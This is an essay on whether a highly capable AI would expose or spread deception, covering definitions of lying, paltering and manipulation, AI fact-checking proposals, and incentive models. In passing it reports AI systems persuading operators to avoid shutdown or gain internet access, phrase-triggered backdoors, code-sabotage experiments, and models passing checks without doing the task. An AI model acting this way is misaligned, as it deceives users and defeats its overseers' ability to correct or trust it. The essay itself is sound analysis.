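# Would a highly capable, unconstrained AI reduce human deception and self-deception, or manipulate people itself?

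## What counts as deception, manipulation and an unconstrained AI

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People ask these chatbots whether a rumour is true, whether a minister's figures are correct, and often whether they themselves were in the right in a quarrel. People also use them to write advertisements, campaign messages and scams. The systems keep getting better at reasoning and conversation, so it matters whether a much better one would leave people less deceived, by others and by themselves, or more.

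One hope is that an unconstrained AI that reasons far better than any person would pick apart lies and political spin faster than anyone could produce them, and might also show people where they are fooling themselves. The opposing worry is that the same ability could be used to deceive and manipulate people. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Christian Tarsney, 2024) describes two forms of this risk. Human bad actors could have a model write a different misleading message for each of a million people, or pose as a crowd of supporters on social media. Later systems with goals of their own might persuade their operators to connect them to the internet, or talk them out of shutting the systems down at a crucial moment.

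People who disagree about this question often use the same words for different things. Some use "deceive" to mean a deliberate act, which a program may be incapable of, while others use it whenever someone ends up with a false belief. "Unconstrained" has at least four meanings, and a person can welcome an AI that is unconstrained in one sense but fear one that is unconstrained in another. These terms need definitions before we can work out how much depends on a system's ability, its aims and its constraints.

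### Lies, palters and bullshit

Lying is asserting what one believes to be false in order to be believed. A politician who knows that their plan will raise everybody's taxes is lying if they say, "Nobody will pay more tax under my plan." This definition is close to the traditional one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false, and intends that person to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false, and nobody need believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War thinks that his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins, but tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive anyone about where Gris was.

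The politician could instead say, in an example from Tarsney, "under my plan, some people may have to pay higher taxes". This is true even if everybody will pay more, but most listeners will gather that their own taxes probably won't rise. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering. It can work through a false hint, as here, or through selective reporting. Tarsney also imagines a news channel that accurately reports an endless run of crimes by members of one group, until viewers conclude that the group is unusually criminal.

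Paltering isn't always wrong. In a story retold by PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when pursuers who did not recognise him asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. Some philosophers would call any statement made to deceive a lie, so they would consider both the saint and the politician liars. But it is useful to distinguish paltering from lying, because a rule against false statements doesn't cover paltering.

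Deception is the broader notion. It means causing someone to hold a false belief, either on purpose or because the behaviour was selected for that effect. For example, campaign staff might have a program write ten thousand versions of the tax message, send each to a small group, and keep whichever wins the most support. The winner may well be the sentence about "some people", and it may have won because readers misunderstood it. In that case the message is deceptive even if none of the staff noticed, because the misunderstanding is why the program kept it. By contrast, a chatbot might invent a criminal record for a real person, a confident fabrication of the kind engineers call a hallucination. If nothing in its training favoured making people believe such things, the chatbot has misinformed its user without deceiving him. The distinction is not sharp, though, because training that rewards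 confident answers may favour confident inventions as a class, which would then begin to count as deception.

Another politician, who has not read her own plan, says, "This puts nine hundred dollars back in the pocket of every working family." She chose the figure because it sounds good. She isn't lying, since she has no view about whether it is correct. In *On Bullshit*, an essay that first appeared in 1986, Harry Frankfurt argued that this indifference to the truth is the essence of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the facts to steer people away from them, a bullshitter ignores the facts and hides this from her audience. Frankfurt therefore held that bullshit need not be false. Even if the treasury worked out the saving and got exactly nine hundred dollars, the politician's sentence would still have been bullshit when she said it.

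Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt found his classic examples in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use polling and market research to get every word right. He thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because people who regularly say whatever suits them may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are. He also thought it was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about what they don't know. Researchers have since looked for the same indifference to the truth in language models.

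In *Deeper into Bullshit*, G. A. Cohen describes a kind of bullshit that this account leaves out. Suppose the politician says, "Under my plan, taxation becomes the horizon in which a people encounters its future." Whether or not she cares about the truth, the sentence is obscure, and nobody can make it clear without turning it into something no longer recognisable as a version of what she said. Cohen passes on a test devised by Arthur Brown, which is to add a "not" and see whether the sentence becomes any less plausible. "Taxation does not become the horizon in which a people encounters its future" is just as plausible, so nobody who accepted the original had grasped a claim in it. As Cohen says, the test misses plenty of other rubbish, such as grossly bad arguments. An admirer can repeat the politician's sentence sincerely, so this kind of bullshit doesn't require indifference to truth.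 An indifferent speaker may also happen to say something clear and true, which isn't bullshit on Cohen's account.

Cohen had set out to refute Frankfurt but came to think that Frankfurt was describing an activity and he was describing its product. That seems right, and Frankfurt's sense matters more for a question about speakers, human or artificial. The difference also affects how bullshit can be detected. Cohen's kind is in the text, where a good enough reader can find it, although Cohen declines to define "clear" and doubts that anybody can do so helpfully. But Frankfurt's kind may leave no trace in the text. An honest politician who had done the sums would say the nine-hundred-dollar sentence in exactly the same words.

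### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have struggled to define it more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya into doing X instead of Y and turns to other methods. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call most of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

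A natural definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses a person's reason, is too narrow if taken literally. It fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, and hardly anything else. It doesn't fit Irving's tactics, because Tonya deliberates before giving in. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that its target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers slanted wording but not nagging, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. A still looser definition, covering any influence that isn't rational, is too broad, because it includes dressing up for an interview and showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs.

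There are ways to repair the idea that manipulation gets round the target's reason. On Massimo Renzo's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, the manipulator exploits the target's efforts to respond to reasons in order to make those efforts fall short. A definition therefore needs "exploiting" as well as "getting round". Michael Klenk thinks the fault is carelessness, because a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether his method shows her any reason to do as he wishes. This closely resembles Frankfurt's account of bullshit, applied to influence instead of assertion.

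Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by their effect on the target's beliefs and behaviour, whereas the accounts above look at what happens in the target's or the manipulator's mind. He calls a person's conditions "semi-ideal" with respect to a question when she has all the relevant information available to humanity, roughly the public record, and enough time to think, given how hard the question is. He doesn't assume that she thinks well, so she may still draw the wrong conclusion. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under them. "Endorse" means approve for her actual situation. For example, if she were fully informed, she might think that her uninformed self ought to find out more,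 although she would no longer need to do so herself.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a voter gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the tax plan will slow the economy, and would give it 0.6 after studying the public record at leisure. Call these p and q, and call r her probability after hearing a speech. In the simplest case the speech is deceptive if it tends to produce

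|r − q| > |p − q|

which here means leaving her below 0.3 or above 0.9. An opponent of the plan who frightens her up to 0.95 has deceived her, even though he pushed her in the right direction. One who gets her to 0.85 has oversold his case and hasn't deceived her. For questions with more than two answers Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choices are less tidy. There he compares the option she takes with the one she would have taken had the speaker kept quiet, and the statement is manipulative if, from the semi-ideal position, she would think the new option worse.

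This definition suits machines because it doesn't mention intention. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, and anyone who grants that they do must still find out which ones a given model has. Tarsney's better argument is that the danger doesn't depend on the answer. A system that talks voters into supporting an authoritarian has done so whatever is going on inside it. Researchers could also apply the definition experimentally, at least in principle, by measuring what people believe before hearing the system, after hearing it, and after examining the evidence at length. Tarsney concedes that doing this properly would take thousands of working hours for a single model, and proposes safeguards that take less work.

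Tarsney deliberately leaves truth out of his test for deception. If the test were whether people end up with correct or justified beliefs, a system could pass it while concealing evidence of vaccine side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney doesn't want machines, or developers acting through them, to make that sort of decision for people. But under his test, telling people the truth can count as deception. A whistleblower who truthfully reveals something that no public record contains may lead listeners away from what the record supports, and she has then deceived them unless her own testimony counts as available information. Some people would also cling to a comfortable falsehood with all the documents in front of them, and an AI that argued such a person out of it would be deceiving them by Tarsney's definition. This result is awkward for anyone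 who hopes that AI will cure self-deception, and it is a reason to keep false belief in the definition of deception and use Tarsney's conditions as a check on influence more generally.

### A speaker who says only true things

Suppose an adviser never says anything false and can predict exactly how each listener will react to each possible wording. A patient asks it about an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose surgery when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures state the same fact. The adviser has to use one of them, or at least put one first. It knows which decision each wording leads to, so it seems to choose the decision when it chooses the words. One might conclude that it cannot avoid manipulating people.

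If manipulation is hidden influence, framing a patient's choice seems to count as manipulation, because the patient doesn't notice the framing. Some defenders of "nudges", small deliberate changes in how a choice appears, reply that since some framing is inevitable, choosing one on purpose isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

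This works well against a human surgeon who picks a frame for its effect. It applies less easily to the perfect predictor, which causes no accidental bumps because it foresees every one, so we have to judge the predictor by its reason for choosing a frame. An adviser that says "survival" because the hospital earns money from operations is in Jones's position, but one that gives both figures and suggests that the patient sleep on it is not, even if it foresaw what she would decide.

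Tarsney's definition gives a different, more lenient verdict. The standard is the decision the patient would endorse after seeing both figures and taking her time. Suppose she would endorse the operation, and would have chosen it had the adviser kept quiet. Then the survival wording is harmless, but the fatality wording is manipulative if it scares her off. Perfect foresight helps the adviser behave well here, because the adviser can work out in advance which wording won't lead her away from the decision she would endorse.

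Tarsney's definition still misses two kinds of case. First, the adviser may use a trick of wording to steer the patient to the operation she would have endorsed anyway. Tarsney accepts this because he judges influence by where it leads people, even if it works through heuristics, but many patients would feel manipulated. More seriously, reflection doesn't settle every choice. If a voter with all the documents would think two candidates equally good, then moving her from one to the other doesn't lead her to an option she would think worse. A speaker with perfect foresight could do this to every such voter in a country, and possibly decide an election, using only true sentences and without manipulating anybody in Tarsney's sense. To count this as manipulation, we have to consider why the speaker chose its wording. Ability alone therefore doesn't make the adviser a manipulator, but a more capable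 adviser with a bad aim can do more harm without saying anything false.

### Truthfulness, honesty and self-deception

Truthfulness is saying only what is true, and honesty is saying only what one believes. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying calls a statement truthful when the speaker believes it, which is honesty as defined here. In one of the entry's examples, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He is honest because he believes it, although it is false. In another, Sartre's prisoner is dishonest because he says something he doesn't believe, even though it happens to be true.

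We infer people's beliefs from long experience with human psychology. We lack that experience with language models, so we can treat a model as believing whatever its answers to neutral questions indicate it holds true. If a model consistently answers that a plan raises taxes, even when the question is worded in different ways, but then writes a leaflet for the plan's author denying it, the leaflet is dishonest. If the model also gets the tax question wrong under neutral questioning, the leaflet is false but honest. More knowledge would correct the honest mistake but not the dishonesty. Tarsney similarly distinguishes hallucination from deception. Hallucination is a shortfall of capability that should shrink as systems improve. Deception depends on what systems aim at, and he expects it to grow more serious with capability if nothing else changes.

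Each sentence in a palter is truthful and honest, but Owain Evans and colleagues, whose proposal Tarsney discusses, hope that truthful systems would still expose it. A user who suspects a palter could ask the system whether an impartial auditor would judge its last statement misleading, and a truthful system would have to admit it. Tarsney likes the idea but doubts that it is enough. Nobody can question a campaign leaflet, unwary users won't think to ask, and a sufficiently capable system might subtly discourage the right questions by building unearned trust.

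Self-deception is holding a belief because one wants it to be true, despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, though most of the evidence available to her suggests otherwise. Philosophers who model self-deception on lying have held that Allison must know the truth at some level and hide it from herself, but it may be enough that her wish biases how she reads the evidence. The definition covers both possibilities. It excludes a parent who has never had any sign of trouble and is simply mistaken.

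### How developers make and steer a language model

Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage of text. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the right prediction more likely. Over trillions of words, the model learns many facts, because facts help it predict text. Because the procedure rewards likely text whether or not it is true, the model also learns to continue a conspiracy theory as a conspiracy theorist would.

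The next stage is training on human ratings, in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers commonly fit a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model towards answers that score well. This turns a program that only continues text into a helpful conversation partner. It is also selection in the sense that matters for deception, because raters who cannot check an answer can only reward one that looks right or pleases them. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly add automatic checks, which are harder to satisfy with an answer that only looks right, though a model may still learn to pass the check without doing the task.

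A company that builds a product on the model, usually called the operator, then adds its own instructions. The model receives these as ordinary text before each conversation, and the user normally doesn't see them. The operator can use them to set the model's name, tone and permitted subjects, and to tell it which side to take.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a letter designed to cheat a pensioner, and often add a separate filter to block what the training misses. If a developer lets anyone download the model, other people can retrain it to stop refusing. This retraining changes what the model will do on request, but it doesn't teach the model new facts or train it to give more weight to accuracy.

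### Four meanings of "unconstrained"

The word "unconstrained" covers four conditions, and an AI system can meet any combination of them. For example, a company could advertise a chatbot as uncensored and let it discuss anything, but quietly instruct it to favour the owner's political party. That chatbot would be unconstrained in some senses but not others.

An AI without refusals does whatever its user asks. It gives a historian a frank account of an atrocity, helps a journalist with a rumour that a cautious model would avoid, and writes a fraudster's letters. Removing refusals doesn't by itself make an AI truthful, because refusals block lies as well as truths. The effect on human deception should therefore depend on what users want. If most of them want to know what is true, people will be somewhat better informed on sensitive subjects.

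When people ask for an AI without an imposed viewpoint, they mean one whose developer and operator don't tilt its answers on contested matters. There is more reason to hope that this kind of AI would reduce deception, since an owner could easily use hidden instructions to make an AI deceive people on the owner's behalf. Tarsney also warns against turning growing capabilities towards "inculcating a party line chosen by developers or regulators". But a model without such instructions can still be biased, because its training text and the people who rate its answers have leanings of their own. A model that is even-handed on politics could also still tell each user what that user wants to hear.

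Another sense of "unconstrained" is working without human oversight, so that nobody reviews what the system says and nobody can correct it or switch it off. This becomes pressing with agents, which run a language model over many steps and let it send messages, write programs and use other software. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the system's aims. If they are good, the lack of oversight means that no government or company can order the system to keep quiet about an embarrassing truth. Tarsney thinks the most dangerous systems are those that conceal bad aims, and without oversight nobody can detect the concealment.

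People think least about the limits on speed and volume. A model can hold millions of serious conversations at once, where a person can hold only one, and it can fit each to its listener and use as many invented names as its operator likes. The same capacity would let it check every sentence of every speech on the day it is given. Removing this limit multiplies whatever the system was already doing, so good checking and deception would probably both increase, and which grows faster may depend on who gets the machines first. Tarsney points out that the persuasive efforts of rival parties won't reliably cancel out, because one campaign might gain a real advantage merely by having a cutting-edge system a few months before the other.

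## The argument that a better reasoner would expose deception

Politicians and companies can mislead people partly because few people have time to check what they say. An AI that could check everything might change what they get away with. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of advanced AI, made a version of this argument in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. His main example was COVID-19. The American public health agency stopped other laboratories from testing for the virus while it botched its own test. European governments haggled over vaccine prices and got their doses late, which Shulman estimates lost them ten or a hundred dollars for every dollar they saved. He thinks such self-destructive policies are "only sustainable by deep epistemic failures", meaning that they survive because the people who could stop them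 don't understand what is going on.

Shulman imagines a public AI adviser called HonestGPT, whose forecasts everyone knows are the best available. If a minister ignored its advice and got a bad result, voters would judge the minister much more harshly than they would today. A minister who followed the advice could cite it if things went wrong. Even a local official in Wuhan would have had less reason to play down the first COVID-19 cases, because following the adviser would have protected him from blame.

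Shulman was mostly talking about bad policy, but the argument applies to deception in general. We can set it out as five premises:

1. Deception survives mainly because checking what people say is costly.
2. Capable AI makes checking cheap.
3. The AI reports what it finds.
4. People listen to its reports and believe them.
5. Speakers who expect exposure become more honest.

A more capable AI most directly reduces the effort needed to check claims. The other premises also depend on who runs the AI and how people respond to it.

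### Checking a minister's crime figure

Suppose a minister says, "Our policing policy cut crime in the capital by 20 per cent." An AI checker could first confirm that recorded offences fell by 20 per cent, from 50,000 in the year before the policy to 40,000 in the year after. It could then check whether the year before was unusually bad. If the average over the previous five years was 44,000, crime is only 9 per cent below its usual level. The checker could also find similar cities that didn't adopt the policy. If crime there fell by 15 per cent over the same period, the same fall in the capital would have left 42,500 offences. On this comparison, the policy prevented about 2,500 offences, or 6 per cent, while the minister credited it with preventing 10,000.

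A good statistician could do all this in a few days, but few voters can hire one. The comparison doesn't quite prove what the policy did, because the capital may have differed from the other cities in some way nobody recorded. A careful checker might say there is a 70 per cent chance that the policy reduced crime. Shulman expects AI to be especially useful on questions like this, where people with an agenda tend to talk as though the probability were 100 per cent or zero.

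The minister could also say, "Since we introduced our policy, crime has fallen by 20 per cent." This is true, but most listeners will take it to mean that the policy caused the whole fall, so it is a palter. For such cases, Shulman proposes having an AI predict how a statement will change its audience's beliefs about questions that have known answers. If the typical listener will believe that the policy prevented 10,000 offences, and the best estimate is 2,500, the checker can flag the sentence as misleading without calling it false. An AI that accurately predicted readers' reactions would also save most of the work that Tarsney's test for deception requires.

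Other things ministers say are much harder to check. "We will make our streets feel safe again" has no deadline and no measure of success. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests scoring vague claims by a weighted average over their plausible interpretations. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the minister's supporters and opponents will choose different ones.

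People may also disagree about values. If the policy worked by having officers search many more young men, a checker could count the searches and report how many found nothing, but it could not settle whether 2,500 fewer offences justified them. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist who is hopeful about AI and democracy, accepts that no amount of intelligence can undo such conflicts. Other statements contain almost nothing to check. When the minister says, "This government stands with our police," she is telling people whose side she is on, and hardly anyone in the audience takes that as a factual report.

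### Whether cheap checking is what's missing

Journalism offers some evidence that deception persists where checking takes a lot of work. Shulman points out that even news outlets with a bad reputation seldom invent a source or a quotation, because a rival can easily expose them. Instead, they mislead people by choosing which true stories to report, like the news channel in Tarsney's example. Showing that such a selection is unrepresentative takes statistical work that few critics have time for.

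However, many false beliefs survive even though anyone can look up the answer in a minute. Shulman's example is young Earth creationism, which almost no scientists accept. He replies that an ordinary person may be unable to tell that scientists agree, or that their agreement is reliable. This seems right, but it changes what the first premise means. Much of the effort of checking a claim goes into working out whom to believe, and a faster checker doesn't reduce that effort unless people already trust it.

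The mechanical part of checking is getting cheap. Forethought describes a tool for "rhetoric highlighting" that would break an article into its claims, fetch the works it cites, and underline loaded language or citations that don't support their sentences, with a one-line explanation when the reader hovers over the underlining. Another tool would collect a politician's past statements and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. It would compare the facts with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, then give the politician a reliability score for each type of claim. Forethought estimated that, at late-2025 prices, assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and highlighting everything a person reads in an hour would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds. The cost of highlighting is too high for most individuals but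 trivial for an article with a million readers.

*The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI favours the checker even though it also makes fabrication easier, because true records agree with one another and a deceiver has to make false ones agree. Suppose the minister wanted to fake the fall in crime. She could have the police reclassify burglaries as lost property, but insurance claims, hospital admissions and surveys of victims would still show the old level. Each additional source of data is another record she has to falsify consistently. The essay therefore predicts that sustained deception will become harder as phones, cameras and computers record more of what happens.

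This argument rests on two assumptions, both stated in the essay. The first is that checking a claim takes much less effort than building a coherent fabrication, which won't be true where data are sparse or events are close to random. The second, more important assumption is that no single party controls all the data and the AI. A government that controls the police records, the hospitals and the AI that checks claims against them can make all three support the same false account.

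Developers can check mathematics and programming automatically, but no such check can settle whether a policy reduced crime. An AI could train on millions of independent predictions about individual people's lives. For large events like recessions or national crime waves, Shulman notes, there is only one history to learn from, and its events are not independent of one another. He still expects a very capable reasoner without political bias to do much better than human experts do now. He may be right, but an AI's record of checking arithmetic is weak evidence of how reliably it can judge claims about the causes of crime.

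### Who controls the checker

The argument also depends on the AI reporting what it finds. If the minister's own department runs the checker, the department may instruct it to use the flattering baseline. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and gets an answer very favourable to OpenAI. Even if the answer were correct, the user would have no good reason to believe it. *Building Political Superintelligence* raises the same concern about AI agents that act for voters, because the companies that own the models can alter them at any time.

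Shulman proposes that rival groups build or audit their own checkers. Left-wing and right-wing computer scientists would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it represents as true. If the techniques work, both models should give the same answer about the minister's policy. A voter who understood none of the details could still see that political opponents had reached the same result. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions accepting the same age for the dinosaurs. He adds that conservatives might more readily believe an unwelcome finding from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company, than from a model built by people they regard as opponents.

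The comparison with scientists is weaker than it looks, because scientists can gather separate evidence, such as different fossils. Two models trained on much the same internet text may agree because they share a mistake. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that in Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material from the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Several checkers with the same gap in their sources would probably have agreed with each other.

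A model may also have hidden instructions that are hard to detect. A developer can train it to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and then to serve someone else's interests. Shulman said in 2024 that buyers would find it very difficult to rule this out in a model from another company or country. He hopes researchers will eventually develop rules of reasoning and audits strict enough to catch any falsehood from even a superintelligent AI trying to deceive people. In the closest experiment at the time, researchers had GPT-4 try to insert hidden flaws into computer programs, and their methods caught only some of the flaws.

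The hopeful argument depends on an AI that is unconstrained in some senses but not all. The AI must have no imposed viewpoint, and the argument is stronger if it also has no limits on speed and volume. But the argument would be much weaker if the AI had no human oversight, because people would have to take its honesty on trust.

### People who do not want to know

Even if an honest checker reported that the policy prevented 2,500 offences, the minister's supporters might not read the report, or might not care. Forethought concedes in *Design Sketches* that most people won't care enough to seek out such tools. A reader who commented on a later Forethought article suggested that motivating people to see accurately may be most of the task. On this view, much political talk exists to maintain alliances. Someone who repeats the 20 per cent figure is showing loyalty to the minister's party, and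 they take a correction as an attack on their friends.

This behaviour makes some sense. A voter's mistaken belief about crime policy does him very little harm, because it will almost never decide an election. But if he says at dinner that his party's minister exaggerated, the others at the table may think less of him right away.

However, people do seem to learn from reliable information when they see it. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that American voters knew more about their representatives where newspapers covered those representatives more. Voting there was also less partisan, and the legislators worked harder. Shulman observes that hardly anyone wants a news service that admits to lying. Even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, which means "truth". Many readers of the *New York Times* may want to hear that their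 side is right, but they also want a source that seems honest and rigorous. If it became obvious which sources really were honest, some of them would turn to those sources.

Shulman also argues that only some people need to listen. Political leaders have a strong interest in knowing what works, whether or not the public does. And if 5 per cent of voters took the checker seriously and voted accordingly, the effect could be enormous. Moving 5 per cent of the electorate to the other side would turn a 52 to 48 win into a 47 to 53 loss. But those voters would have to be willing to switch, and Shulman says elsewhere in the interview that people who consume a lot of political news often do so because they enjoy having their views reinforced. The keenest users of a political fact-checker might therefore be the least likely to change their votes.

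Some people don't check claims because it takes effort, and others because they would prefer not to know. Forethought has good answers for the first group. A social media platform or web browser could show the checker's notes by default. Journalists and other experts could also use the tools on everyone else's behalf, just as everybody gets a better forecast from weather satellites though almost nobody looks at the data. But a platform that makes money from angry users may not want to add the notes.

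Defaults won't do much for people who want to keep a belief, because they can switch the notes off. AI may make things worse for them. Shulman imagines a believer who notices that honest AI systems tend to weaken people's faith. She wouldn't buy a product that promised to lie to her, but she might well ask her AI to help her stay true to her values, and let it choose her news and some of her company. The AI would reason normally about everyday matters, such as whether her taps work, but differently about her religion. Early on, it might lead her to stop thinking about how she had set it up. AI could also change the position of fringe views, which have few capable advocates at present. Young Earth creationists, for example, can find only a tiny number of scientists worldwide to speak for them. With AI, any group could have as many tireless and well-read advocates as it liked.

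People may also give up on finding the truth without wanting to believe any particular falsehood. The commenter on Forethought's article points out that a flood of convincing fakes can have this effect even if nobody believes them, because people correctly notice that they can't tell what is real and fall back on their own side's word. If fifty reports about the crime figures are circulating, all with charts and half of them fake, trusting the party is a fairly reasonable shortcut for someone with only ten minutes to check them.

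Shulman takes all this seriously, but his best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding and that people will largely converge on the facts. He relies mainly on the history of science, whose findings won acceptance despite opposition from many powerful people. That history is somewhat encouraging, but science won people over partly because they could see what it produced, such as engines and medicines. A correct estimate of how many burglaries a policy prevented produces nothing so visible. His optimism seems most justified where a mistake soon hurts the person who makes it, as with a buyer of a bad pension, and least justified for the political claims he mostly discusses.

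### What speakers do when they expect exposure

Even if most voters ignore the checker, the minister may change what she says because she fears the few who don't. Forethought expects most of the benefit of its tools to come from this deterrent effect. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) tests it directly with human fact-checkers, in a randomised experiment run with a leading fact-checking organisation. Politicians whose statements were checked then made fewer incorrect statements, and the effect lasted for several weeks. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with how much such counts ordinarily vary.

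But the politicians didn't replace their false statements with true ones. In another version of the paper, Mattozzi and colleagues report that fact-checking left the number of correct statements unchanged. Politicians tended instead to say nothing, or something nobody could verify. Our minister might drop the 20 per cent and announce that she is "turning the tide on crime". She might also talk about immigration that week. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance* predicts a similar shift on a larger scale. As lying gets harder to get away with, people who want to control opinion will put their effort into deciding which truths the public pays attention to.

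Silence still reduces deception, since a minister who says nothing about crime figures gives no one a false belief about them. Vague statements are harder to judge, because a phrase like "turning the tide" may leave listeners with much the same false impression as the original figure. Forethought acknowledges that people could game its reliability scores, for example by saying only boring things or by deleting old predictions, and suggests tracking this behaviour too. A checker could similarly report that only one in ten of the minister's statements about crime was specific enough to test, though voters might not punish her for it. Forethought thinks removing blatant rhetoric would be a big gain even if slippery language replaced it. This judgement isn't based on data, but it seems plausible for figures that voters or investors act on directly.

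The experiment may not tell us much about a world where AI checks everything. A politician who expects only occasional corrections can accept the embarrassment and carry on much as before. One who expects every false claim to be corrected within seconds has far more reason to be careful, but also more reason to learn to avoid testable claims. How far exposure deters her also depends on how much it harms her compared with what she gains from the false claim. Forethought contrasts societies in which people expect honesty and look into suspected breaches with societies in which lying is so common that nobody bothers to punish it. Exposing the same false claim could end a politician's career in the first kind of society and draw no comment in the second.

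### Early gains and losses that reinforce themselves

If people's response to a lie depends on how honest they already expect each other to be, an early change could grow. This idea is central to a 2026 article by Forethought, which sorts the possible effects of AI on public understanding into good, bad and ugly. The good effects come from tools like the ones above, along with better forecasting and education. The bad effects can arise without ill intent. Plausible but wrong material may pile up faster than anyone can verify it, or people may lose the habit of thinking for themselves. The ugly effects are deliberate, such as automated propaganda, surveillance, and campaigns to discredit tools that would help people check claims. The review *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the dangers to people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs.

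Forethought thinks AI's effect on deception could go either way, because people with good information are better at choosing good sources. The Scientific Revolution built on its own successes in this way. Cults reinforce bad information by cutting members off from relatives who might question the group. AI adds new feedback loops. Developers train future models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so inaccurate text now can make later models less accurate. And if the first widely used assistants are honest, users may come to expect honesty and reject dishonest ones.

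Self-reinforcement doesn't by itself imply an extreme outcome, though. Suppose a 10-point improvement in the accuracy of people's sources leads them to choose better sources and gain another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. The total gain approaches 20 points. If each gain instead led to a slightly larger one, the process would continue until something else limited it. Forethought gives examples of loops but doesn't estimate their strength, so we can't tell which case applies.

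What Forethought does offer is a reason to think the usual brakes will weaken. In the past, spreading falsehoods on a large scale took many willing helpers, and the worse the falsehoods got, the harder it was to recruit them. AI can replace the helpers. People also used to have time to adapt, by learning to distrust a new kind of trick or by setting up institutions to catch it, and AI may change things faster than they can manage. According to *Building Political Superintelligence*, the disruption that followed the printing press took roughly two centuries to work through. Forethought notes in passing that runaway deterioration may be more likely than runaway improvement. I would add no more weight to this than Forethought does, 

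which rests the suggestion on two deliberately simple scenarios.

The order in which people adopt the tools could still matter a great deal. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will soon do much of the work of building checkers, so anyone willing to pay for the computing power can quickly get a strong one. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right ones. An early checker that is biased in ways that flatter its users might keep them because they were used to it.

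All five premises are empirical, so thinking about an ideal reasoner cannot establish them. Researchers can measure how much time and effort AI needs to check claims, how accurate it is, and whether people believe its corrections, and they have begun to run experiments on both the checking and the corrections. They can also measure how speakers respond to exposure, as Mattozzi and colleagues did with human fact-checkers. Whether an AI reports what it finds has to be tested for each system, and again whenever the owner changes the model or its instructions. The claim that deception survives mainly because checking takes too much time and effort is the hardest to test, since a proper test would need a society in which checking was already easy and people trusted the results.

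## When truth wins between a speaker and a listener

The last premise of the hopeful argument was that speakers who expect exposure become more honest. Economists study claims like this with simplified models, in which a speaker knows something, a listener has to act on it, and both reason perfectly about what the other will do. Real people don't, but the assumption is useful here because where perfect reasoners still fail to share the truth, more intelligence alone won't fix the problem.

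### What exposure has to cost

Suppose the minister is deciding whether to claim that her policy cut crime by 20 per cent, although she knows that most of the fall had other causes. Let g be what she gains if people believe the claim and nobody exposes it, c what she loses if somebody does, and q the probability of exposure. She gains g with probability 1 − q and loses c with probability q. If saying nothing is worth zero to her, lying pays when

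(1 − q)g > qc

which is the same as q < g/(g + c). Say she would gain 10 thousand votes from the lie and lose 40 thousand if someone exposed it. Lying then stops paying once q rises above 10/50, or 0.2. With a one in ten chance of exposure she expects to come out 5 thousand votes ahead, and with a three in ten chance she expects to end up 5 thousand behind.

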